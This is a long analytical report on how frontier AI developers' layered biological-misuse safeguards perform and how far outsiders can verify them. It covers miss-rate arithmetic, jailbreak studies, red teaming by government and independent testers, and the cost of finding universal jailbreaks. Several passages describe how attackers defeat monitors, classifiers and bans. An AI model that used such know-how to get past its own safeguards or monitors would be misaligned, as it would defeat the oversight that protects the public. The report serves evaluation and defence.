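Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of what a filter detects would help people evade it. An overall miss rate reveals much less, and OpenAI and xAI have both published such rates, but a high rate could still show attackers which layer to target. A company with a weak filter therefore has both a security reason and a commercial reason not to publish its miss rate, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains the omission.

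A company may have a layer that it doesn't mention. Google DeepMind may well have continued its offline review for Gemini 3 Pro, since it had already built the system. But a company may also lack some of the layers its competitors describe. The 2025 Grok cards mention no monitoring of users after release. In November 2025 and April 2026, xAI listed real-time safety monitoring among the measures it would "continue to explore", which suggests that it did not yet have a full version. By September 2026, it was describing monitoring of both sessions and users as one of its layers.

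Neither Google DeepMind's reports on Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro nor xAI's cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 give the share of ordinary biology questions that a filter blocks. Security is a poor explanation for leaving this figure out.

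## How much protection the layers give together

ChatGPT agent is the best case for working out what a whole safeguard stack achieves, because OpenAI published test results for both its safety training and its monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares defence in depth to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. An attack can still get through if all the layers share a weakness, and testing each layer separately cannot show whether they do.

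### Multiplying the published figures

The usual way to calculate the chance that an attack gets past every layer is to multiply the layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is correct only if the layers fail independently.

OpenAI's safety training failed on 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts. Its topical classifier caught 96.0% of biological content, and its reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful material in its own test. The system blocks a reply only if both tiers flag it, so together they would catch

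0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or 80.4%

and miss 19.6%. If the monitor's misses had nothing to do with the training's failures, the share of hard prompts that got past everything would be

0.121 × 0.196 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Without that assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 12.1%. At one extreme, the monitor catches every unsafe answer that the training lets through. At the other, it misses all of them and adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

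P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is zero if they are independent and positive if the layers tend to fail on the same inputs. With OpenAI's figures, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between failures | Hard prompts that get past both |
|---|---|
| −0.18 (lowest possible) | 0% |
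| 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% |
| 0.75 (highest possible) | 12.1% |

Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the share that gets through.

The 80.4% also assumes that the two tiers miss replies independently, but this assumption hardly affects the result. A reply gets through if either tier misses it, so the pair catches more when both tiers miss the same replies. The pair would catch 83.8% if the misses overlapped completely and 79.8% if they didn't overlap at all.

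### Why 2.4% is not a measured rate

OpenAI tested the three components on different material. To combine the results properly, a reader needs to know how many of the unsafe answers behind the 12.1% figure the monitor would have blocked. OpenAI could have counted these, since it had both the answers and the monitor, but it did not publish the number.

The true share could be above or below 80.4%. The monitor's test was deliberately hard, and the monitor may do better when the training fails blatantly. But early versions of the monitor were running while the red teamers worked, so they may already have adapted their best prompts to get past both layers.

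Failures are also likely to overlap because some requests are harder than others for every safeguard. Suppose one prompt in ten is cleverly disguised, and that the training fails on 70% of these and the monitor on 80%. To match the published average failure rates, the training would have to fail on about 6% of the other prompts and the monitor on about 13%. About 6.3% of all prompts would then get past both, which is about 2.6 times the 2.4% found by multiplying the two averages. This overlap occurs even though the two layers fail independently within each group of prompts.

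The training and the monitor also use the same OpenAI classes of biological risk, so any mistake in those classes would affect both. Neither test would count such a mistake as a failure, so it would increase the real danger without raising any published miss rate.

Finally, engineers have long known that backup systems fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest, because one cause can disable several at once. Attackers adapt and look for such a cause. Using a monitor from a different company may not solve the problem, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have measured correlated errors in language models from different vendors.

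### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attacks on seven safeguards at once. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and used 100 harmful requests from a public test. The safeguards included a filter for unnatural text, two probes that read the model's activations, and a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies). Their automated attacker had information about the defences and tried many versions of each request to find one that worked.

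Without any safeguards, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model was so much stronger than the other six safeguards that the researchers also tested those six without it. The table compares ways of estimating how often attacks would succeed against those six.

| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six single-safeguard rates | 14% |
| Count the requests on which all six failed when attacked separately | 47% |
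| Attack the six together | 57% |
| For comparison: the best of the six alone | 65% |

The multiplied figure is far too low, partly because each single-safeguard rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. The second method avoids this error, but its estimate was still too optimistic by ten percentage points. In four tests with pairs of safeguards, the pair did no better than the stronger safeguard alone.

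Adding the guard model to the six cut the attack success rate from 57% to 2%. The guard model alone would have cut it to 3%, so it provided nearly all of the protection. It did worse when another language model wrote the attacks: 19% got past it, even with a thirtieth of the search budget. A long list of safeguards is therefore poor evidence of strength unless the developer also shows how much each one contributes.

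The combined layers refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. When the researchers tested each safeguard alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which alters the input to the next safeguard.

These numbers should not be applied to ChatGPT agent or Claude, because Vicuna is a weak model from 2023, most of the six safeguards hardly worked against this attack, and the requests covered many subjects besides biology. The study is better evidence about how to test layers, since testing them separately gave the wrong answer for both safety and usefulness.

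Evidence from stronger models is less complete. Sharma and colleagues replayed old attacks with and without their prototype's classifiers, and SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer biological classifiers turned off. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a separate classifier and the two combined, but these are all parts of one layer. None of these studies removed the layers one at a time from a product in public use and let attackers adapt to each version. A developer could run such a test, using the same red teamers and tasks for each version.

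### One answer or thirty

Suppose 2.4% is right after all. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts would then have a chance of

1 − 0.976⁵⁰ = 0.70, or 70%

of getting at least one harmful answer. A stack that stops 97.6% of hard prompts still cannot keep every piece of information from someone persistent.

In the developers' threat models, however, an attacker needs dozens of answers. At a 2.4% success rate per attempt, getting 30 would take about 1,250 attempts on average, each of which could draw attention. To see what bans add, suppose, using invented figures, that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, which would end the project, and that a universal jailbreak works on 95% of attempts.

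| How the attacker works | Average attempts for 30 answers | Chance of 1 answer before a ban | Chance of 30 answers before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts against training and monitor (2.4% succeed) | 1,250 | 71% | Under 0.01% |
| Separate attempts against training alone (12.1% succeed) | 250 | 93% | 12% |
| Universal jailbreak (95% succeed) | 32 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, the layers together do almost nothing to stop an attacker from getting a single answer, but they are extremely effective against a long project until someone finds a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak raises the attacker's success rate and removes most of the failed attempts that would have exposed the attacker. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic put so much effort into guarding against universal jailbreaks, and why an average block rate is a poor measure of safety.

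The table leaves out the search for the jailbreak. An attacker is most likely to be banned during that search, because it produces many failures. Someone who copies a published jailbreak skips the search. The developer could then find the attacker only through a later review that recognises harmful exchanges the live checks missed.

Bans must also keep users from returning. If a banned user can open a new account in an hour and continue with the answers already collected, the ban delays them by only an hour. The 1% in the table is a guess because OpenAI did not publish the real figure, and its enforcement test on red teamers did not measure how quickly they could return.

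### Measuring the attacker's time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure better suited to long projects than the share of prompts blocked. Threat-model experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get them all answered. The developer records how many answers each red teamer has obtained after a given number of hours.

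Constant bans would disrupt this test, so the researchers measure the effect of bans separately. Red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get around the bans to work out how large the penalty should be.

The next step converts the delay into risk:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

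In this equation, *p* is the attacker's chance of success after a given time, *r* the number of requests, *Q* the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time spent evading them. Suppose a project needs 60 requests at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 50 days. The attacker's chance of success after 80 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days with an unguarded model. The safeguards' benefit depends on how many attackers would give up before day 80, which experts have to estimate.

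Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Risk rose quickly and then levelled off at a higher level. In their example, which used illustrative settings rather than data, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. The researchers warn that this argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause great harm, and that a month may be far too slow for such threats.

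The closest published figure for a 2025 system is from Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, where each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours to get eight answers. The challenge used a research system that did not ban users. The time included finding the jailbreak, and the figure does not measure how long the next 30 answers would have taken.

### What filtered training data would add

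Filtering the training data can reduce how much an attacker gains when the live checks fail, though it doesn't change how often they fail. If a filter removed 80% of the useful detail from the model's answers, a 2.4% failure rate would leak about as much as a 0.5% failure rate would from an unfiltered model. The 80% is an invented figure, used here to illustrate how the two kinds of protection multiply.

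Filtering is also probably the most independent layer, because a prompt that gets past both the model's refusals and its monitor still cannot extract information the model never learned. Small-scale tests by O'Brien and colleagues support this. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking against automatically optimised prompts, while circuit breaking held up better against prompts containing 16 worked examples. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

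This advantage shrinks when the model can browse, because a universal jailbreak could make an agent look up the text that was filtered out. The point is theoretical for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI described no filtering of its training data, and the 2.4% calculation includes no protection from filtering.

### OpenAI's experts against the whole system

Tests of the complete system are better evidence than multiplying the results for separate layers, which is so unreliable. OpenAI gave a version of ChatGPT agent, with its safety training and early versions of the monitors, to 16 experienced red teamers who all had doctorates relevant to biosafety. Each red teamer chose a scoring guide based on a path in OpenAI's threat model and tried to score as highly as possible.

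The testers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and sent the other 69 for review even though they thought them safe. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI fixed or allowed each one before release.

Sixteen of the 179 submissions, or 9%, met OpenAI's own standard for serious risk. This is not a failure rate, because testers submitted only conversations they found noteworthy, which leaves out ordinary failed attempts. Some submissions were complaints about needless refusals, and a single submission could contain several conversations. If all 16 came from the 110 submissions that testers considered unsafe, about 15% of those met OpenAI's standard.

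A clear strength of the test was that it judged several conversations together, so it could detect a dangerous collection of answers that each looked minor. A test of single replies would miss this. But OpenAI did not say how many testers produced the 16 submissions, how long they took or whether one technique lay behind several of them, which would be much more worrying than unrelated successes. OpenAI also did not report repeating the campaign on the repaired system, so the result describes the safeguards before their final fixes.

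### Can novices get help with the safeguards on?

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a trial that measured what people without biological training could achieve with a guarded model.

| | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Anthropic, safeguarded Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 to 48 in each group | 24, in three groups of eight |
| Time | One hour per quiz | Up to 16 hours over two to three days |
| Task | Written questions about making a toxin or a bacterial agent | A detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus |
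| Compared with | Web search and other resources | Web search, and a model without safeguards |
| Way past the safeguards | Participants had to find their own | A tool that ran an expert's jailbreak |

OpenAI first tested its method on red teamers without a biosafety background, then recruited contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. Everyone had at least a day to get used to the product. Each person took one quiz without a language model and another with ChatGPT agent. The quizzes had 10 to 15 questions, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

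| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterial agent | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI reported p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 from a test of whether the effect was larger than *d* = 0.6, where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores. These values don't prove that ChatGPT agent gave no help, because the test didn't check for smaller effects. With an effect of exactly 0.6, the average person with ChatGPT agent would beat about 73% of those without it. Judging by the published margins, that would be a gain of about 13 points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the other.

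High p-values mean that the test found no evidence of an effect this large, and they also give some evidence against one. If OpenAI had tested whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, the p-values would have been about 0.05 for the toxin quiz and 0.01 for the bacterial quiz. A large effect is therefore unlikely on the bacterial quiz, and the evidence against one on the toxin quiz is borderline.

Smaller effects are still quite possible. The margins allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the toxin quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the other. With groups of this size, an ordinary significance test would miss a true effect of *d* = 0.3 roughly three times in four. OpenAI nevertheless cited the trial as showing that novices could not gain significant uplift by collecting information in small pieces, although the trial did not statistically test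 whether there was any uplift.

The quiz subjects were also an odd choice, because OpenAI had built its detailed threat model around a respiratory virus and neither quiz concerned a virus. OpenAI's high-risk dual-use class covers only self-replicating agents, so it excludes toxins, though the weaponization class could still apply. People with ChatGPT agent scored higher only on the toxin quiz. The difference could easily be chance, but it would have been worth checking.

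OpenAI's trial also had no group using a model without safeguards. If ChatGPT agent gave little help, that could be because the safeguards worked or because an hour was too short for any model to make much difference.

Anthropic's design avoids this problem. One group had only internet search tools, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, so the task could detect real help. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only search tools.

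The comparison between the jailbreak and web search is weak evidence because each group had only eight people. A trial of that size would detect an effect of *d* = 0.6 only about one time in five, and the effect would have to be about 1.5 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The jailbreak could therefore have given considerable help beyond web search even though the trial found no significant difference. The gap between the jailbreak and the unguarded model is stronger evidence because it was large enough to detect even in groups this small. It suggests that the jailbroken model was much less useful than the unguarded one.

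Technical problems complicated the trial, and Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days instead of two. The extra day should have helped them, which makes their low scores more convincing, unless the problems cost them more than a day of useful work. Anthropic checked that the tool could produce answers about virology and helped people who reported errors. It called the results preliminary and warned that other jailbreaks may not degrade a model's answers as much. The trial supports the claim that getting past the safeguards is not always enough, but it tested only one jailbreak.

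A much larger trial shows why a control group with an unguarded model is important. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work on harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. If they had been on and the result had been the same, a developer might have credited the safeguards with the lack of improvement.

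Even this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. People with access to models did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Measuring this partial progress would also make trials of safeguards more sensitive.

Written tasks can give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biological problems, giving them up to 13 hours. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This is only weak evidence that the new stacks failed, because the tasks were stand-ins for dangerous work and a well-designed safeguard should have allowed many of them. Also, only 11% of participants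 used Claude Opus 4.

However, the participants could switch between models from different companies and compare the answers, as a real attacker could. Safeguards on one model protect less if another model of similar ability will answer the same question.

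## What outside testers could and could not confirm

The developers produced nearly all of the published figures on their own safeguards. OpenAI tested its own monitor, Anthropic tested its own classifiers, and each company chose the test material. The weight these figures deserve depends partly on who else could have checked them.

Anyone with an account can check how a product treats ordinary questions. A hospital microbiologist could put 200 routine questions to ChatGPT or Claude and count how many are blocked. That count would predict the burden on that laboratory better than any published average. But users often can't tell whether the model declined to answer because of its training or a classifier blocked the answer. OpenAI also forbids users of ChatGPT agent to bypass its safeguards, so anyone who tests them without permission risks a ban.

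Testers invited by the company can do much more. They may be able to see how a monitor produced its result, test one layer with another switched off, and compare the product with a version without safeguards. But they depend on the company for this access, and the company's summary is often the only detailed account of what they found.

Only the company can check some of its claims. Outsiders cannot count the accounts it bans, see what it removed from the training data, or confirm that its classifiers run on every platform.

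### The UK institute's attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before the release of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitors' chains of thought. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards during the tests so the testers could probe parts of the system separately.

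The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. They did some of this work on o3 with an older set of safeguards. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for further testing.

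Finding seven attacks could mean that the system was weak or that the test was very thorough. The testers knew far more than a real attacker would, so an outsider would have struggled to find the same attacks. But OpenAI supplied the questions that the testers tried to get the system to answer, so the tests could not show whether its policy overlooks something dangerous. OpenAI also did not publish how long each attack took to find. If the seventh took ten times as long as the first, that would be good evidence that the repairs were working.

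The collaboration continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed product configuration mistakes that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the monitor alone would have missed these mistakes because the content never reached it.

OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags, so an attacker who tried the same thing would probably lose the account. This is an inference, because OpenAI had turned off its bans for the testers, and it would be much easier to assess if OpenAI had published the number of flags. For example, if each flag had a 1% chance of leading to a ban (an invented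 figure), an attacker who set off 30 flags would lose the account about 26% of the time, and one who set off 300 about 95% of the time.

UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access but gives no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that it had found and reported a number of attacks on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with the companies to fix them. Both the testers and OpenAI therefore say that the attacks existed, but only OpenAI says that there were seven and that the patches worked.

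### FAR.AI's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. FAR.AI warned that monitoring could be a single point of failure, but judged ChatGPT agent more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

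Forty hours is a short test. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average, although they were attacking a different system. A skilled team that finds no complete bypass in 40 hours has shown little more than that the system isn't easy to break.

FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that in the team's next test, GPT-5's safeguards against CBRN misuse were stronger than o3's, but the team still got past all of the real-time ones. OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release. GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor models as ChatGPT agent, so the earlier result probably made those monitors look stronger than they were, unless the fault lay in how OpenAI had connected them to GPT-5.

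In this rare case, the tester published its own account of a serious failure. The account is only a few sentences long, and FAR.AI planned to share more after a disclosure period. The same account mentions critical vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4's safeguards, again without details. UK AISI helps fund FAR.AI, so the two groups are not entirely separate checks on the developers.

### Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

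The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests before and after release. The testers had models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores in real time. The scores help an attacker a great deal because they show whether a change to a prompt has brought it closer to getting through, while an ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked it.

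The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. Another came from a system the testers had built to improve attacks automatically. These findings are strong evidence that outside testing improved the classifiers, but much weaker evidence of how good they became, because Anthropic doesn't report the number of jailbreaks, the hours of effort or any result from a final round of testing.

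CAISI's part is the hardest to assess. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the work and, like UK AISI, referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI also gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent to test its biological safeguards, but OpenAI's accounts include no separate CAISI result on biology.

The CAISI result that OpenAI did describe concerns computer security. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of a user's session. Its complete attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI found the flaws in the released product, whereas UK AISI had found its seven attacks while testing prototypes and older models.

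### Tests of abilities, and two checks of a single layer

An outside test that a developer cites in a document about safeguards may provide no evidence about them. For example, eight SecureBio staff used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, mainly to find out what the model could do. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. These results support OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High, but they do not measure how well the safeguards contain it.

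Outside testers also assessed the abilities of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The company did not name them, so readers cannot ask them what they tried, how long they had or whether they agree with the published summary.

Outside checks of a single safeguard are rarer still, and the clearest examples are from 2026. In one, SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and found the fault in the variant's safety training. SecureBio published the finding itself.

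The other concerns training data filtering. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning. This is broadly consistent with the experiments on language models, although it cannot show what filtering did for any chatbot.

### How much effort an attack takes

The most useful measure UK AISI has published is how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The table adds figures from Davies's talk and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

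| What the testers attacked | Expert effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards of the earlier model | 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack | UK AISI |
| Biological safeguards of the later model | Over 7 hours, using a new attack | UK AISI |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
| One model's safeguards on biology | About 5 hours | Davies |
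| The same model's safeguards on other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Safeguards against hacking help in OpenAI's newest chatbot, May 2026 | About 6 hours | The Star |

The roughly fortyfold increase, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, probably came mostly from deliberate work on biological safeguards. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and the same model could be about 30 times easier to break on subjects its developer had defended less.

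However, the fortyfold figure compares one attack on one model with one attack on another. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and a lucky guess could cut seven hours to two. The figure also cannot serve as an industry average, because UK AISI found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even in well-defended subjects such as biology, coverage could be uneven, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

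Seven hours is also less than the average of 27 hours that Anthropic's red teamers needed for a high-risk attack on its last-generation classifiers. The figures come from different attackers and perhaps different systems. UK AISI's staff do this work every day, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. Still, someone planning a project of several months could spend either amount of time on an attack. Whether the developer notices during those hours matters more, and the institute's figures do not cover that.

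UK AISI and Anthropic also disagree about how useful a jailbroken model is. Anthropic's small trial suggested that a jailbroken model was much less useful than an unguarded one. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and reports that jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. UK AISI's finding should count for more on accuracy, because it has tried many jailbreaks and Anthropic tested only one. But UK AISI also cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answer, and Anthropic's trial came closer to measuring that.

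Hours of expert work may soon be a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI's list of red-team posts up to late November 2026 includes no newer figure for the human effort needed to defeat biological safeguards.

### Four companies under the same test

FAR.AI instead measures attacks by their cost in dollars. In July 2026 it tested four models in the same way and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built software to recombine them, then ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and other dangerous subjects. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated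 how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every subject; $24 for cyber alone |

This is the best public comparison of whole safeguard stacks, because the tester chose the attacks and applied them equally to every company. The ranking matches how much the companies had disclosed, with Anthropic and OpenAI publishing the most about their layers and doing best. Four models are too few to prove that more open companies have stronger safeguards, but the result makes it harder to assume that a company that publishes no figures has strong safeguards it keeps private.

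A developer can report a low average success rate for jailbreaks even if one of them works well. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 answered only 0.73% of requests with jailbreaks. That figure could be accurate even though FAR.AI needed just $58 to find a jailbreak that worked, because xAI measured how often a set of attacks succeeded, while FAR.AI searched for the most effective one, as an attacker would.

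The $14,000 figure is not a guarantee for the other two models. FAR.AI used only well-known building blocks, held some attacks back, and found that for some models an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker would also have to build or obtain similar software. Because the test treated each product as a whole, it cannot show whether refusals, monitors or classifiers stopped the attacks.

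### What critics say, and why the developers redact

Outside opinion of the 2025 disclosures was mixed. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent industry-leading. It praised the detailed system card and extensive external red teaming, but left open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman was much less impressed by Google DeepMind and xAI. Ho and Berg wanted more detail about developers' private tests.

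A more basic problem is that even the well-documented tests describe a system that no longer exists, because the company patches the attacks that testers find. Readers learn that the old version had at least seven holes and that the company closed those seven, but not how hard it would be to find an eighth. OpenAI and Anthropic could solve this by bringing in new testers after the last repair and publishing how many hours they worked and what they found, even if they found nothing.

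The developers have reasons for withholding material. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. Anthropic says it redacted its safeguards report because the full version includes proprietary information, material that could help an attacker, and preliminary analyses that may change.

Public safety is a good reason for developers to withhold detailed threat models, test questions and descriptions of working jailbreaks. A threat model that lists the critical steps in making a weapon, for example, would also serve as a guide to making one. That risk is a poor reason to withhold totals such as the number of accounts banned in a month.

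Developers can also let an outsider read material the public cannot see, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss. An outsider who reviewed a full safeguards report in a similar way could confirm whether the public summary is fair without releasing anything dangerous.

### What stayed closed

Because the full threat models stayed private, outsiders can check whether the safeguards fit assumptions such as weeks of persistent use, but not whether those assumptions are sound.

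The developers' test sets also remained private. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its monitor on the hard cases behind its 83.8% recall, or judge whether biologists would agree with the labels. If OpenAI gave the set to one trusted evaluator, that evaluator could check both without making the questions public.

Outside testers could not confirm how often the safeguards wrongly blocked people in everyday use. OpenAI did not say how many people it had banned for seeking biological weapons help or how many of them came back, and the only public evidence on its enforcement is a two-day exercise with its own red teamers. OpenAI names the kinds of controls that protect the model's weights from theft, but reports no test of them.

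The most awkward gap is between the systems tested and the systems in use. OpenAI's expert red teamers and the participants in Anthropic's large studies attacked earlier safeguards than the ones in use. Partway through SecureBio's test, ChatGPT agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on 20 selected questions fell below o3's. Readers can learn very little about the released agent from those scores.

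Companies can test the same version of a model that they release. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic did this in its final rounds of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those evaluations tested the model's abilities, and its safeguards also include classifiers, settings and review queues that the company can change at any time. Testers who attacked Anthropic's public product could not have discovered that the biology classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

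A developer could give an outside evaluator permanent access to the live product to run the same private questions every month. This would show whether protection had weakened since launch, but the evaluator would need access to every platform to catch a failure like the one at Anthropic.

### Would the 2026 rules reveal more?

All the government tests in 2025 were voluntary. Since then, Anthropic has changed its policy and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). A rule would reveal what a single layer contributes only if it required someone to test the system with and without that layer and publish the difference.

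Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 provides for external review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer who sees the unpublished evidence could judge whether it supports the company's conclusions, which a reader of the redacted version cannot do. But a document review can show a layer's effect only if Anthropic has already measured it.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so publishing it would not tell outsiders how often a filter misses dangerous content. Whistleblower protection may matter more, because an employee could know that a layer was switched off even if no outside tester did.

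New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The shorter deadline could reveal failures sooner, but an incident report comes after a layer has failed and does not measure how well it normally works. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

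The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask for the missing numbers, rerun a private test set or have a layer switched off. Whether auditors do any of this will depend on how they interpret their task. If they check only that a developer followed its own framework, the developer could pass every year without anyone learning what its monitor adds to its safety training.

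### The main claims and the strongest outside check of each

"None" means that no outside result is public. A tester may have reported one to the company in private.

| Developer's claim | Strongest outside check | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering keeps weapons knowledge out of a chatbot | None on a flagship model; UK AISI tested filtering in protein models | How much text the developers removed, and the effect |
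| OpenAI's safety training handles hard biology requests safely | SecureBio's 2026 test of a GPT-6.2 Astra variant without its outer classifiers | The scores of the 2025 models |
| OpenAI's monitor catches 83.8% of hard cases | UK AISI attacked the monitors while reading their reasoning, as OpenAI reports | The figure itself |
| Anthropic's classifiers make universal jailbreaks hard to find | CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions in 2025; FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 | Hours and number of jailbreaks in the government tests |
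| OpenAI has patched the seven universal attacks | Further rounds with UK AISI, by OpenAI's account | A published retest of all seven |
| Safeguards seldom block harmless biology | SecureBio's 2026 test, in which GPT-6 Astra let through 95.3% of benign requests | The rate in everyday use |
| Bans stop a persistent attacker | None; OpenAI turned bans off for UK AISI | Flags before a ban, time to act, users who return |
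| Google DeepMind's safeguards make harmful help substantially harder to extract | FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 | Everything about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
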